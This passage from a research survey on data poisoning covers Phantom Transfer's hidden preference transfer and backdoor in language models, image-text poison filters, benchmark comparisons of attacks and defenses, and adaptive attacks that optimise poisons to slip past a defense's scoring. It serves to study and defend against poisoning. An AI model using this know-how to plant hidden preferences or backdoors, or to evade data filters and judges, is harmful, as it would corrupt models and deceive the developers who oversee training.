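*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is even harder to filter. A "teacher" model told to favor a certain person, country or religion writes short answers to ordinary requests. The researchers delete every answer that seems to refer to the target. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even if the two models come from different companies.

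The experiments tested four targets on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each model answered 50 versions of a question about its favorite leader, country or religion, and the measure of the effect was how often the model named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

The researchers tried 11 defenses, none of which used the training loss. Two compared word frequencies, two asked a language model to find suspicious examples, and one had a language model paraphrase every response. Four looked for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the text. The other two were a classifier trained on real poisons and, as a control, the random removal of 10% of the data. Some versions had information that no real defender would have, such as the target and a full description of the attack.

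The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after four of these defenses.

| Defense | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language-model judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every response | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on real poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

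On this model, paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets, although the rate for the United Kingdom went up. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing here. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but no defense worked on all four targets. Individual rates are also noisy, since one answer changes a rate by two percentage points.

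The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The basic versions caught every poison in a test with an odd trigger word, so the misses weren't simply due to bad filters.

The experiments don't show whether a loss filter would do better. In the main tests every training example was a poison, so any filter that deletes part of the data leaves only poisons, as with availability attacks on images. In a separate test, the attack's strength depended on the fraction of poisons, not their number. A training set with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples had as much effect as one with 4,000 among 10,000. To weaken the attack, a loss filter would therefore have to remove poisons at a higher rate than clean examples, but the poisons are fluent short answers, so their loss probably wouldn't set them apart.

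The attack also worked when half of the 50,000 examples were clean. In this backdoor version, the model favored Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan, and the attack again survived paraphrasing and the informed judge. Checking the finished model worked better against the standard attack. When the researchers questioned these models directly, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for an unpoisoned model. Backdoored models were much harder to catch.

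### TraceGuard's combination of signals

TraceGuard is a filter for paired images and text. Its developers, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Anti-Backdoor Learning), argue that to work, a small set of poisons in a large clean dataset must push the model in a common direction. This can leave traces even when each example looks plausible. For instance, if many unrelated images share a target phrase, their texts are close together while the images are not.

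The filter computes six features of this kind with existing image and text models, so it doesn't need the training loss or a trained victim model. It turns the features into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It then uses shared phrases or sharp gaps in the features to decide which examples to remove and how many.

In tests of 19 attack configurations in 2026, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. After retraining, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the configurations. But against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons and the attack's success rate still rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%.

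TraceGuard's tests also included attackers who knew how it works, with mixed results. Rewording the poisons didn't help two of the attacks. For a third, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons that TraceGuard caught to 12.67% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Changing both images and text hid 99% of the poisons in another attack, but it also weakened the attack itself, whose success without any defense fell from 87.40% to 8.07%.

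TraceGuard also missed the poisons of one backdoor, BadCLIP++, at every poison fraction tested below 5%. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets without any poison, or 20% if the data came from several sources.

Li and colleagues did not test their filter on Phantom Transfer, and their results provide little evidence of how it would perform there. Five of the filter's six features compare images with text, so it would need substantial changes to work on text-only instruction data. It is also designed for poisons that are a small minority of the data and have something in common, whereas Phantom Transfer spreads a faint preference over thousands of different answers.

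## What did common benchmarks reveal about earlier tests?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own attack or defense, using a network, dataset and training procedure they chose. When two such results differ, the cause may be the methods or the test conditions. A benchmark removes some of this doubt by testing many methods under the same conditions.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, built a benchmark for targeted and backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They started with four published attacks that keep the original labels:

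- Feature collision perturbs each poison until its features are very close to the target's, so a classifier that fits the poison tends to give the target the same label.
- Convex polytope places several poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.
- The clean-label backdoor perturbs images to make them hard to classify and then adds a small patch, which the network learns to rely on.
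- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives poisons the features of images with a patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

### Four attacks, four different tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created one of the original tests for each attack, all on CIFAR-10. They ran 100 trials per attack and chose the images at random.

| Attack | Victim's network | What the victim trains | Poisons | Poison budget | Success |
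|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | AlexNet variant | All layers, on 50,000 images | 50 | No fixed limit | 92% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18 | Last layer, on 500 images | 5 | 25.5/255 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Narrow ResNet | Whole network from scratch, on 50,000 images | 500 | 16/255 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | AlexNet variant | Last layer, on 50,000 images | 800 | 16/255 | 69% |

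These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because every column differs. The original paper called feature collision clean-label, but the attack didn't limit how much each pixel could change, and one of its poisons was a photograph of a cat altered beyond recognition.

In three of the tests, the victim takes a network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10 images that include the poisons. This setup is odd because developers normally fine-tune a network to adapt it to new data.

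The original experiments were also small, with 30 trials each for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope, and ten for the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10. With ten trials, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 16 percentage points.

### Changing one thing at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed only one part of each test. In the table, "normal preprocessing" means random crops and flips plus normalization, which rescales color values to a standard range.

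| Change to the test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normal preprocessing and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Poison budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
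| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's main text gives the convex polytope attack a 19% success rate against normal preprocessing and SGD, while its detailed results give 12%. Either way, a training procedure that most developers already use stopped the attack most of the time.

Preprocessing probably did more than SGD to stop feature collision. With the same preprocessing and the Adam optimizer, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than with SGD. Convex polytope succeeded 37% of the time with Adam, so switching to SGD seems to have weakened that attack further. Nobody tested SGD without the preprocessing, which would have separated the two effects.

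No single change defeated every attack, and an attack could look robust or useless depending on which change a researcher tested. Convex polytope's success rate barely dropped with a smaller poison budget but fell to 16% on an unfamiliar network. The clean-label backdoor was designed for unfamiliar networks, but its success rate fell to 10% with the smaller budget.

The backdoors' success also depended on the trigger patch. Shrinking the hidden-trigger patch from 8×8 to 3×3 pixels lowered that attack's success rate from 69% to 20%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the hidden-trigger patch, resized to fit, in the clean-label backdoor, that attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

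The choice of classes mattered less than they suggest when they describe success as highly dependent on the pair. With the original pairs, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time and convex polytope 83%. Both did somewhat better with random pairs, so the original choices hadn't inflated the success rates.

### Why the poison fraction is not enough

Researchers usually describe an attacker's resources by the poison fraction. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, with each attack otherwise in its original setting:

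| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope appears far stronger than the clean-label backdoor in a comparison on 500 images, but the ranking reverses on 50,000.

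Poisoning a fixed fraction of the dataset keeps the poisons' average share of each batch the same, but other things change with dataset size. With batches of 128 images and 100 passes through the data, a victim makes about 400 updates on 500 images and about 39,100 on 50,000. Five examples may be too few for a network to learn a trigger, however large their share. A larger dataset also has more clean images that resemble the target, which may pull the target back toward its own class. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't test these explanations.

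The number of poisons isn't enough on its own either. With the dataset fixed at 2,500 images, raising the number of poisons from 25 to 250 increased feature collision's success rate from 22% to 93%, but convex polytope's only from 33% to 49%. A useful report therefore gives both the number of poisons and the dataset size, and compares attacks with both held equal.

A benchmark should also account for how many images an attacker could realistically supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 of them, depending on the class. If an attacker controlled 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, the poison fraction would be 0.01%, a fifth of what gradient matching used on ImageNet in 2020.

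### Results under common rules

In the final benchmark, every attack has the same perturbation limit of 8/255 and uses the same randomly assigned images, and the victim trains with normal preprocessing and SGD. For fine-tuning, the network is pretrained on a different dataset, and the attacker may poison 25 of 2,500 images. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may poison 500 of 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

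| Attack | CIFAR-10 fine-tuning, known network | CIFAR-10 fine-tuning, unknown network | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
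| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three victim networks: 45% on a ResNet-18 (the network the attacker used to craft the poisons), 25% on a MobileNetV2 and 8% on a VGG11. The Tiny ImageNet figures come from only 25 trials each.

### How a fragile attack flatters a defense

Normal preprocessing with random crops and flips reduces the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. A new training procedure that includes these steps could therefore look nearly perfect against this attack, even though its new part prevented at most one success in a hundred attempts.

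A fair comparison uses the same network, optimizer and preprocessing with and without the defense. It also needs an attack that works when the defense is off. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against ordinary training, so a defense tested on them there could hardly fail. Only gradient matching succeeded often enough to be a useful test.

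### APBench and the standing of adversarial training

Availability attacks are easier to compare because researchers already used similar datasets and budgets, but they had tested the newer defenses separately. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) brought together nine attacks on ordinary classifiers, two attacks on networks that learn without labels, eight defenses and four kinds of routine augmentation. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The scores below are from the 2023 preprint, not the final version published in 2024.

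In the main test, the attacker poisons every image in CIFAR-10, and both sides use a ResNet-18. Six of the attacks have a poison budget of 8/255, the same as the adversarial-training budget. The other three follow different limits. One adds blocks of random color, one fills the image with noise in which each pixel depends on its neighbors, and one changes a single pixel by any amount.

The defenses include three simple kinds of image compression that Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed in 2023. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the benchmark uses a severe setting (quality 10). Grayscale conversion discards color. Bit-depth reduction leaves four levels for each color value.

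Adversarial augmentation is a relative of adversarial training. The defender draws five random versions of each image, with changes to brightness, contrast and color, and trains on the version with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,5\}} L(\theta, t_k(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $t_k$ is one random change. AVATAR cleans the images with a generative model before training. Each figure is the victim's accuracy on clean test images. Ordinary training on clean data gives an accuracy of 94.32%.

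| Poison | Ordinary training | MixUp | Grayscale | JPEG | Adversarial augmentation | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a trained network | 15.19% | 25.07% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% |
| Error-minimizing | 20.78% | 31.14% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.47% | 43.07% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
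| Hypocritical (2021 version) | 70.38% | 74.25% | 63.35% | 85.21% | 88.44% | 85.94% | 81.49% |
| Neural tangent | 22.76% | 20.59% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
| Class-targeted | 6.27% | 15.46% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| Color blocks | 13.06% | 18.77% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| Autoregressive | 11.74% | 14.15% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
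| One pixel | 14.69% | 49.27% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |

Many researchers had regarded adversarial training as the strongest defense against these poisons. Here JPEG compression beat it on six of the nine attacks, with far less computation. Adversarial augmentation beat adversarial training on eight, although Qin and colleagues invented adversarial augmentation and trained it for 300 passes instead of 200.

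The one-pixel attack defeats adversarial training because it can change a pixel by much more than 8/255, which the defender's search can't cancel. Against each of the other eight attacks, at least one defense restored accuracy to 86% or more. These poisons give a data owner little protection against a thief who tries several defenses and has some clean images to compare them on.

Grayscale was the least consistent of the stronger defenses. It probably works when the perturbation encodes the label mostly in color differences. If a perturbation raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, for example, the usual brightness formula gives almost no change. A perturbation that brightens or darkens all the colors together survives the conversion, which may be why class-targeted poisons still held accuracy to 11%.

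Two of APBench's settings make adversarial training look worse than it needs to. APBench fixes the defender's budget at 8/255, but in Wen's tests a budget of 4/255 gave 90.47% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, higher than APBench's figures for either JPEG or AVATAR. The ranking of defenses also depends on the poison budget. When Qin and colleagues doubled it to 16/255 for error-minimizing noise, accuracy fell to 55.96% with JPEG but was 77.82% with adversarial training.

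Results on CIFAR-10 also carried over poorly to larger images. On the ImageNet subset, where clean training reaches 72.44% accuracy, JPEG compression reached only 31.73% against error-minimizing noise and 40.98% against the robust version. Grayscale reached 92.27% against robust noise on CIFAR-10 but 3.95% on the ImageNet subset.

### AVATAR's own results

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, introduced AVATAR. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The defender first adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to each poisoned image $\tilde{x}$:

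$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\tilde{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\xi$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise over $t$ steps, and the victim trains normally on the results. With color values from −1 to 1 and $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 contributes about 0.06. The added noise hides most of the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail in its place. The value of $t$ must be large enough to remove the poison but not so large that the object disappears too.

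The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the dataset. AVATAR worked about as well when its diffusion model was trained on different images from the poisoned ones, and when it was trained on small ImageNet images instead of CIFAR-10. Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved a bound on the average distance between a cleaned image and the original. They conclude that imperceptible perturbations can't protect images, but this bound doesn't guarantee that a classifier will learn well from the cleaned ones.

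The AVATAR paper claims that AVATAR outperforms adversarial training, but its comparison covers defensive budgets only up to 4/255, and it describes AVATAR as equal or better "in most cases". In that comparison, adversarial training did worst on robust error-minimizing noise, which was designed to withstand a budget of 4/255. In Wen's tests, larger budgets raised accuracy on that noise to 85.76%, fairly close to AVATAR's 88.49%.

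APBench partly supports the claim, since AVATAR beat adversarial training on seven of nine attacks. The comparison with JPEG changed more. In the original tests, AVATAR won on all seven attacks, but in APBench it won on only three of the same seven:

| Poison | AVATAR, original tests | AVATAR, APBench | JPEG, original tests | JPEG, APBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a trained network | 89.43% | 82.10% | 82.87% | 83.57% |
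| Error-minimizing | 90.95% | 75.62% | 84.65% | 80.72% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 88.49% | 82.42% | 83.66% | 85.44% |
| Neural tangent | 87.95% | 86.22% | 79.26% | 68.72% |
| Class-targeted | 90.71% | 87.75% | 83.44% | 84.08% |
| Color blocks | 85.69% | 76.90% | 69.03% | 80.14% |
| Autoregressive | 91.57% | 88.60% | 85.03% | 84.75% |

The amount of noise may explain some of AVATAR's lower scores. Qin and colleagues used 60 diffusion steps, while Dolatabadi and colleagues had varied the number from 100 to 400. The amount of noise can't explain the JPEG results, which differ by about 11 points in both directions. The same defense's score on nominally the same poison can evidently vary by more than the gap between rival defenses.

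AVATAR does have an advantage on clean data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.16% with AVATAR and 84.99% with JPEG, which was about the same as adversarial training at 8/255. This difference matters to a defender who isn't sure the data is poisoned.

### Testing since 2024

In APBench's main experiments, the attacker poisons all the training data. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), leaving 5% of CIFAR-10 clean raised the victim's accuracy to between 75.6% and 84.2% for three attacks. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack designed for partly clean datasets and reports that adding 20% clean data does not neutralize it.

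Researchers in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data, had also been testing defenses separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticized the inconsistent setups in *SoK* and ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses in 2,040 settings. Some of the crudest attacks were among the strongest. On CIFAR-10, the defenses averaged 71.2% accuracy without an attack and 50.3% when malicious devices sent random noise. They averaged 70.1% under Little is Enough, which hides its changes within the normal spread of updates and had been one of the better attacks on MNIST. Six of the defenses did worse on MNIST than plain averaging when devices sent malicious updates.

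Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Most of the attacks in these papers changed the labels. The reviewers also ran 16 defenses against five attacks on three datasets and found that the defenses' effectiveness varied widely with the setup.

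Averaging over targets can also hide the fact that an attack never works on some of them. An attack that succeeds half the time on every image would score 50%, but so would one that always succeeds on half the images and never on the rest. An attacker with one particular target would need to know which kind of attack it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, therefore recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets, and propose ways to find them using only a model trained on clean data.

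Benchmarks such as PoisonForge now cover language models too. In another, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues poison preference data, the comparisons between responses that developers use to align a model.

### Attacks that stay fixed

Most of these benchmarks run published attacks without adapting them to each defense. A defense that ranks first has done well against those attacks, but this is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works. Dolatabadi and colleagues considered it an advantage of AVATAR that nobody had yet designed an availability attack against diffusion models. That was equally a reason for caution in 2023, because nobody had tried to break the defense.

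Some earlier poisons were designed to defeat adversarial training, but APBench tests this kind of attack only partially. Its robust error-minimizing noise is designed for a defender who trains with a budget of 4/255, but the benchmark's defender uses 8/255. APBench also omits entangled features, which lowered the accuracy of adversarial training in 2023 when the attacker and defender had equal budgets.

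More recent work often has the same gap. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defenses against attackers who know the defense. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two standard attacks and leaves more adaptive triggers and stronger defenses to future work.

Gradient matching recovers most of its strength against random crops and flips once the attacker accounts for them when crafting the poisons. A benchmark that ran only poisons crafted without crops and flips would have wrongly ranked these augmentations as a good defense with no drawbacks.

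## What makes a test against an informed attacker convincing?

How much an attacker gains from studying a defense depends partly on which side can still change its method after the other has acted.

### Who moves last

In an evasion attack, the defender releases a model and the attacker can then study it without a time limit. In a poisoning attack, the attacker must release the poisons before the victim trains on them, so the victim can still choose a different training method.

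*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines how much this order helps the victim. People use the public tools Fawkes and LowKey to perturb their photographs before posting them online. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A company that builds a face-recognition system from the perturbed photographs should fail to recognize the same people in ordinary pictures. The people in the photographs are the poisoners, and the company is the victim.

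The researchers describe the contest as a game in which, each round, users post newly perturbed photographs and the company adds them to its collection. If the company finds a training method that resists every perturbation used before a certain date, it can train on photographs from before that date and ignore the newer ones, because faces change slowly. Users can improve their tools, but they can't alter photographs the company already has, so the researchers conclude that there can be no arms race.

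The experiments used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time perturbed all of their own training photographs, and each result is an average over 20 celebrities. The company's network turned each face into a list of features, and the system identified a new photograph by its closest match in the collection. With an ordinary network, the error rate was 55% to 77% for users of the tools and 8% for everyone else.

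A company that knows about the tools can run them itself. The researchers perturbed photographs of up to 265 of the celebrities and trained the network to recognize each person from both the original and perturbed versions. The error rate for users of the tools then fell to that of the average user. This is easier than adversarial training because the perturbations can't change in response to the network. A separate detector found perturbed photographs of people who weren't in its training data with 99.8% precision and recall.

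A company that knows nothing about the tools can still weaken them by switching to a different network. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on the network its developers had targeted but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey worked against MagFace but caused an error rate of only 16% on a fine-tuned version of CLIP, OpenAI's image model.

The researchers present this as evidence that the company can simply wait for better models. But MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the results mainly show that the poisons fail on unfamiliar networks. The researchers measured the effect of a network's age more directly in a separate test with evasion examples, using images perturbed to fool four networks available in 2015. Another network from that year still had the right label among its top five guesses for 36% of the images, compared with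 86% for a network from 2020.

Switching to a better tool didn't restore the protection. Fawkes 1.0 had completely fooled one network, but that network's error rate was only 6% when users perturbed half their photographs with an older version of Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The system needs only one good match to identify someone, so even a single unperturbed photograph online greatly weakens the protection.

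### When the victim never notices

The victim trains the model after the attacker has poisoned the data, which is an advantage if the victim knows that something is wrong. As Geiping and colleagues pointed out in 2021, the victim of an availability attack can measure the lost accuracy and adjust the training to recover it. The owner of a model with a backdoor or a single targeted error sees no such loss and has no reason to change anything. By the time anyone notices the error, the harm may already be done, for example if a luggage scanner has let the attacker's suitcase through.

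Many targeted poisons fail on an unfamiliar network, so a victim might defeat one by accident. But knowing about an attack doesn't always help, as Draganov and colleagues showed when they tested Phantom Transfer against an informed judge.

The attacker also regains the advantage if the victim's defense is predictable. If a popular training library includes a published defense, an attacker can study it before releasing any data. An adaptive test should simulate this. Cinà and colleagues note that assuming an attacker with complete knowledge isn't always realistic but is useful for testing defenses against the worst case. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* used one attack against every defense and concedes that attacks tailored to each might be stronger.

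### What an adaptive test needs

A test can be adaptive and still be weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses against evasion attacks published at leading machine-learning conferences. The designers had run adaptive tests on almost all of them, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 with known techniques and simpler attacks. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it for the new one.

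In poisoning research, Abad and colleagues counted an adaptive attacker in about 58% of the backdoor defenses they reviewed. (The introduction to their review says that researchers almost never run such tests, which doesn't fit this count.)

One of the 13 evasion defenses shows how a test against an informed attacker can go wrong. The defense is a detector that assumes random noise changes a network's predictions more on an attacked image than on a clean one. Its designers tested it against an attack that averaged over the noise. This made the predictions more stable but also made the network unusually confident, which the detector flagged too. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each attacked image produce the same raw scores as an ordinary image from another class. This cut the detection rate from the 71.4% its designers had claimed to 17%, and to 0% when the attack also averaged over the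 noise.

More generally, let $A(\delta)$ be the attacker's usual objective, $s_\theta$ the score by which the defense judges an example, and $\tau$ the score above which it discards one. The attacker can solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; A(\delta) + \lambda \sum_i \max\big(0,\; s_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - \tau\big)$$

The second term is zero once every poison would pass. Tramèr and colleagues recommend adding such terms only if a simpler attack fails, because the extra terms make the search harder. If the defense includes a step without useful gradients, such as deleting the top 5% of examples, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

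Poisoning adds a difficulty because the score depends on the victim's parameters $\theta$, which the victim hasn't trained yet. A poisoner therefore has to use a surrogate, whereas researchers testing an evasion defense can attack the finished network directly. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best attacks crafted on one network typically succeed less than half the time on another.

The attacker should train the surrogate with the victim's defense and settings, as Geiping and colleagues did. They note that almost any change to the victim's training, even a new learning rate, can spoil poisons crafted on the old surrogate. A test that skips this step may credit the defense when the poisons failed only because the surrogate and the victim were trained differently.

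The test should also cover a range of poison budgets and poison fractions. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often use fractions of 1% and 5%, and they tested fractions from 0.5% to 20%. Clean-label attacks can't always reach the higher fractions, since each class in CIFAR-100 is only 1% of the data. The test should include simple attacks too. BadNets, a basic patch backdoor, still worked 93.8% of the time against one of the defenses Abad and colleagues tested.

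The choice of targets can matter as much as the poison fraction. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues targeted 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images with gradient matching, trying each of the nine wrong labels against undefended networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. A defense tested mainly on the difficult targets would look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing targets that clean networks often misclassify during training, because these are usually easier to attack.

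### When a weak search looks like a strong defense

An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attacker searched badly. Another of the 13 defenses kept only the largest outputs of each network layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then made the loss jump, so gradients were almost useless for choosing a search direction. With adversarial training, the network appeared to keep 50.0% accuracy under attack.

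Tramèr and colleagues first increased the number of search steps from 40 to 400. The loss kept fluctuating, and the attack succeeded mostly by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which reduced the model's accuracy to 0.16%.

Three checks help researchers find a bad search:

- **More steps and more random starts.** If success keeps rising, the original search stopped too early. If the objective jumps around without improving, more steps may not help, and the attacker needs a better way to estimate the gradient.
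- **A budget so large that the attack should succeed.** With no limit on pixel changes, a gradient-matching attacker can turn a dog photograph into an exact copy of the target otter while keeping the label "dog". The two gradients then match perfectly. If the search can't bring the matching objective $B$ close to zero even here, the search is at fault.
- **Poisons from an undefended surrogate.** If these work better than the adaptive poisons, the adaptive search has failed, because an informed attacker could have used them too. The reported result should come from the stronger attack.

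Researchers should also report whether the poisons achieved the attacker's objective, both on the surrogate and on a new network trained with the same defense.

| Was the objective achieved? | Likely explanation if the attack fails |
|---|---|
| Not on the surrogate | The search failed, or the budget allows no good poisons |
| On the surrogate but not on the new network | The poisons don't carry over between training runs |
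| On both | The defense stops these poisons, or the attacker chose a poor objective |

Tramèr and colleagues found several evasion tests with poor objectives, where even a perfect search could have failed to fool the network.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six indicators that automatically detect failed searches in evasion attacks. Similar checks are slower for poisoning because each trial on a new victim model requires another training run.

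### How many failures are enough?

Suppose an attack fails in all $n$ independent trials. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 14% for 20 trials and about 3% for 100 trials. The table also shows the bounds when one trial succeeds.

| Trials | Successes | Observed rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
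|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials in their adaptive test of training on simulated poisons and reported a success rate of 0%, with an error estimate of 5.59 percentage points. Twenty trials are too few to show that the true rate is below 6%, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time. With 100 trials, that chance would fall to about 0.003%, but running them would take about 33 days on one graphics processor, at roughly eight hours for each surrogate and victim pair.

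The trials also need different targets, because ten networks trained against the same target provide little evidence about other images. Even 20 random targets can miss a small vulnerable group. If the attack always works on 5% of images and never on the rest, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is vulnerable.

The bound applies only to the attack that the researchers ran, so more trials can't rule out a better one.

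### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Geiping and colleagues cite a defense by Levine and Feizi (2021) that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each, and classifies new images by majority vote.

Suppose 50 networks are each trained on a separate part of the data, and 35 label an image "otter" while 15 label it "dog". One added poison goes into one part and can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 20 by at most two. Nine poisons can't change the result, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows, provided that each affects only the network trained on its part. Ten could produce a tie, and a single poison could do the same if the vote were 26 to 24.

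A certificate covers only what it states. Tao and colleagues' theorem on adversarial training limits the loss on clean images, but an attack that entangled features lowered accuracy without violating the theorem. Attackers can also make changes larger than the certified limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an evasion attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that did this while keeping the changes invisible to people, and the defense issued a "spoofed" certificate for the attacked image.

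Some proofs about poisoning don't certify a defense. Xu and colleagues use a theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu that gives a minimum poison fraction for making a model reach particular parameters. An attacker with less poison can't reach those parameters, but might cause the same error with different ones.
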